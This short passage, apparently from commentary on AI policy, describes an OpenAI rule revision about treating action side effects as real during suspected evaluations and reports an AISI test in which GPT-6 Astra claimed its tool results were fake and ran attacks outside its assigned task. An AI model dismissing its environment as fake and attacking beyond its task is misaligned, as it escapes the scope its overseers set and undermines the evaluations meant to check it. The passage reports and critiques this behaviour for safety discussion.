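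Under OpenAI's October revision, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. The rule is meant to prevent the excuse that nothing is real. Mowshowitz finds it odd that it mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter at least as much. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI published the rule, and in 89% of the runs the model stated that its tool results were fake. Even if the results were fake, its attacks were outside the task it had been given.
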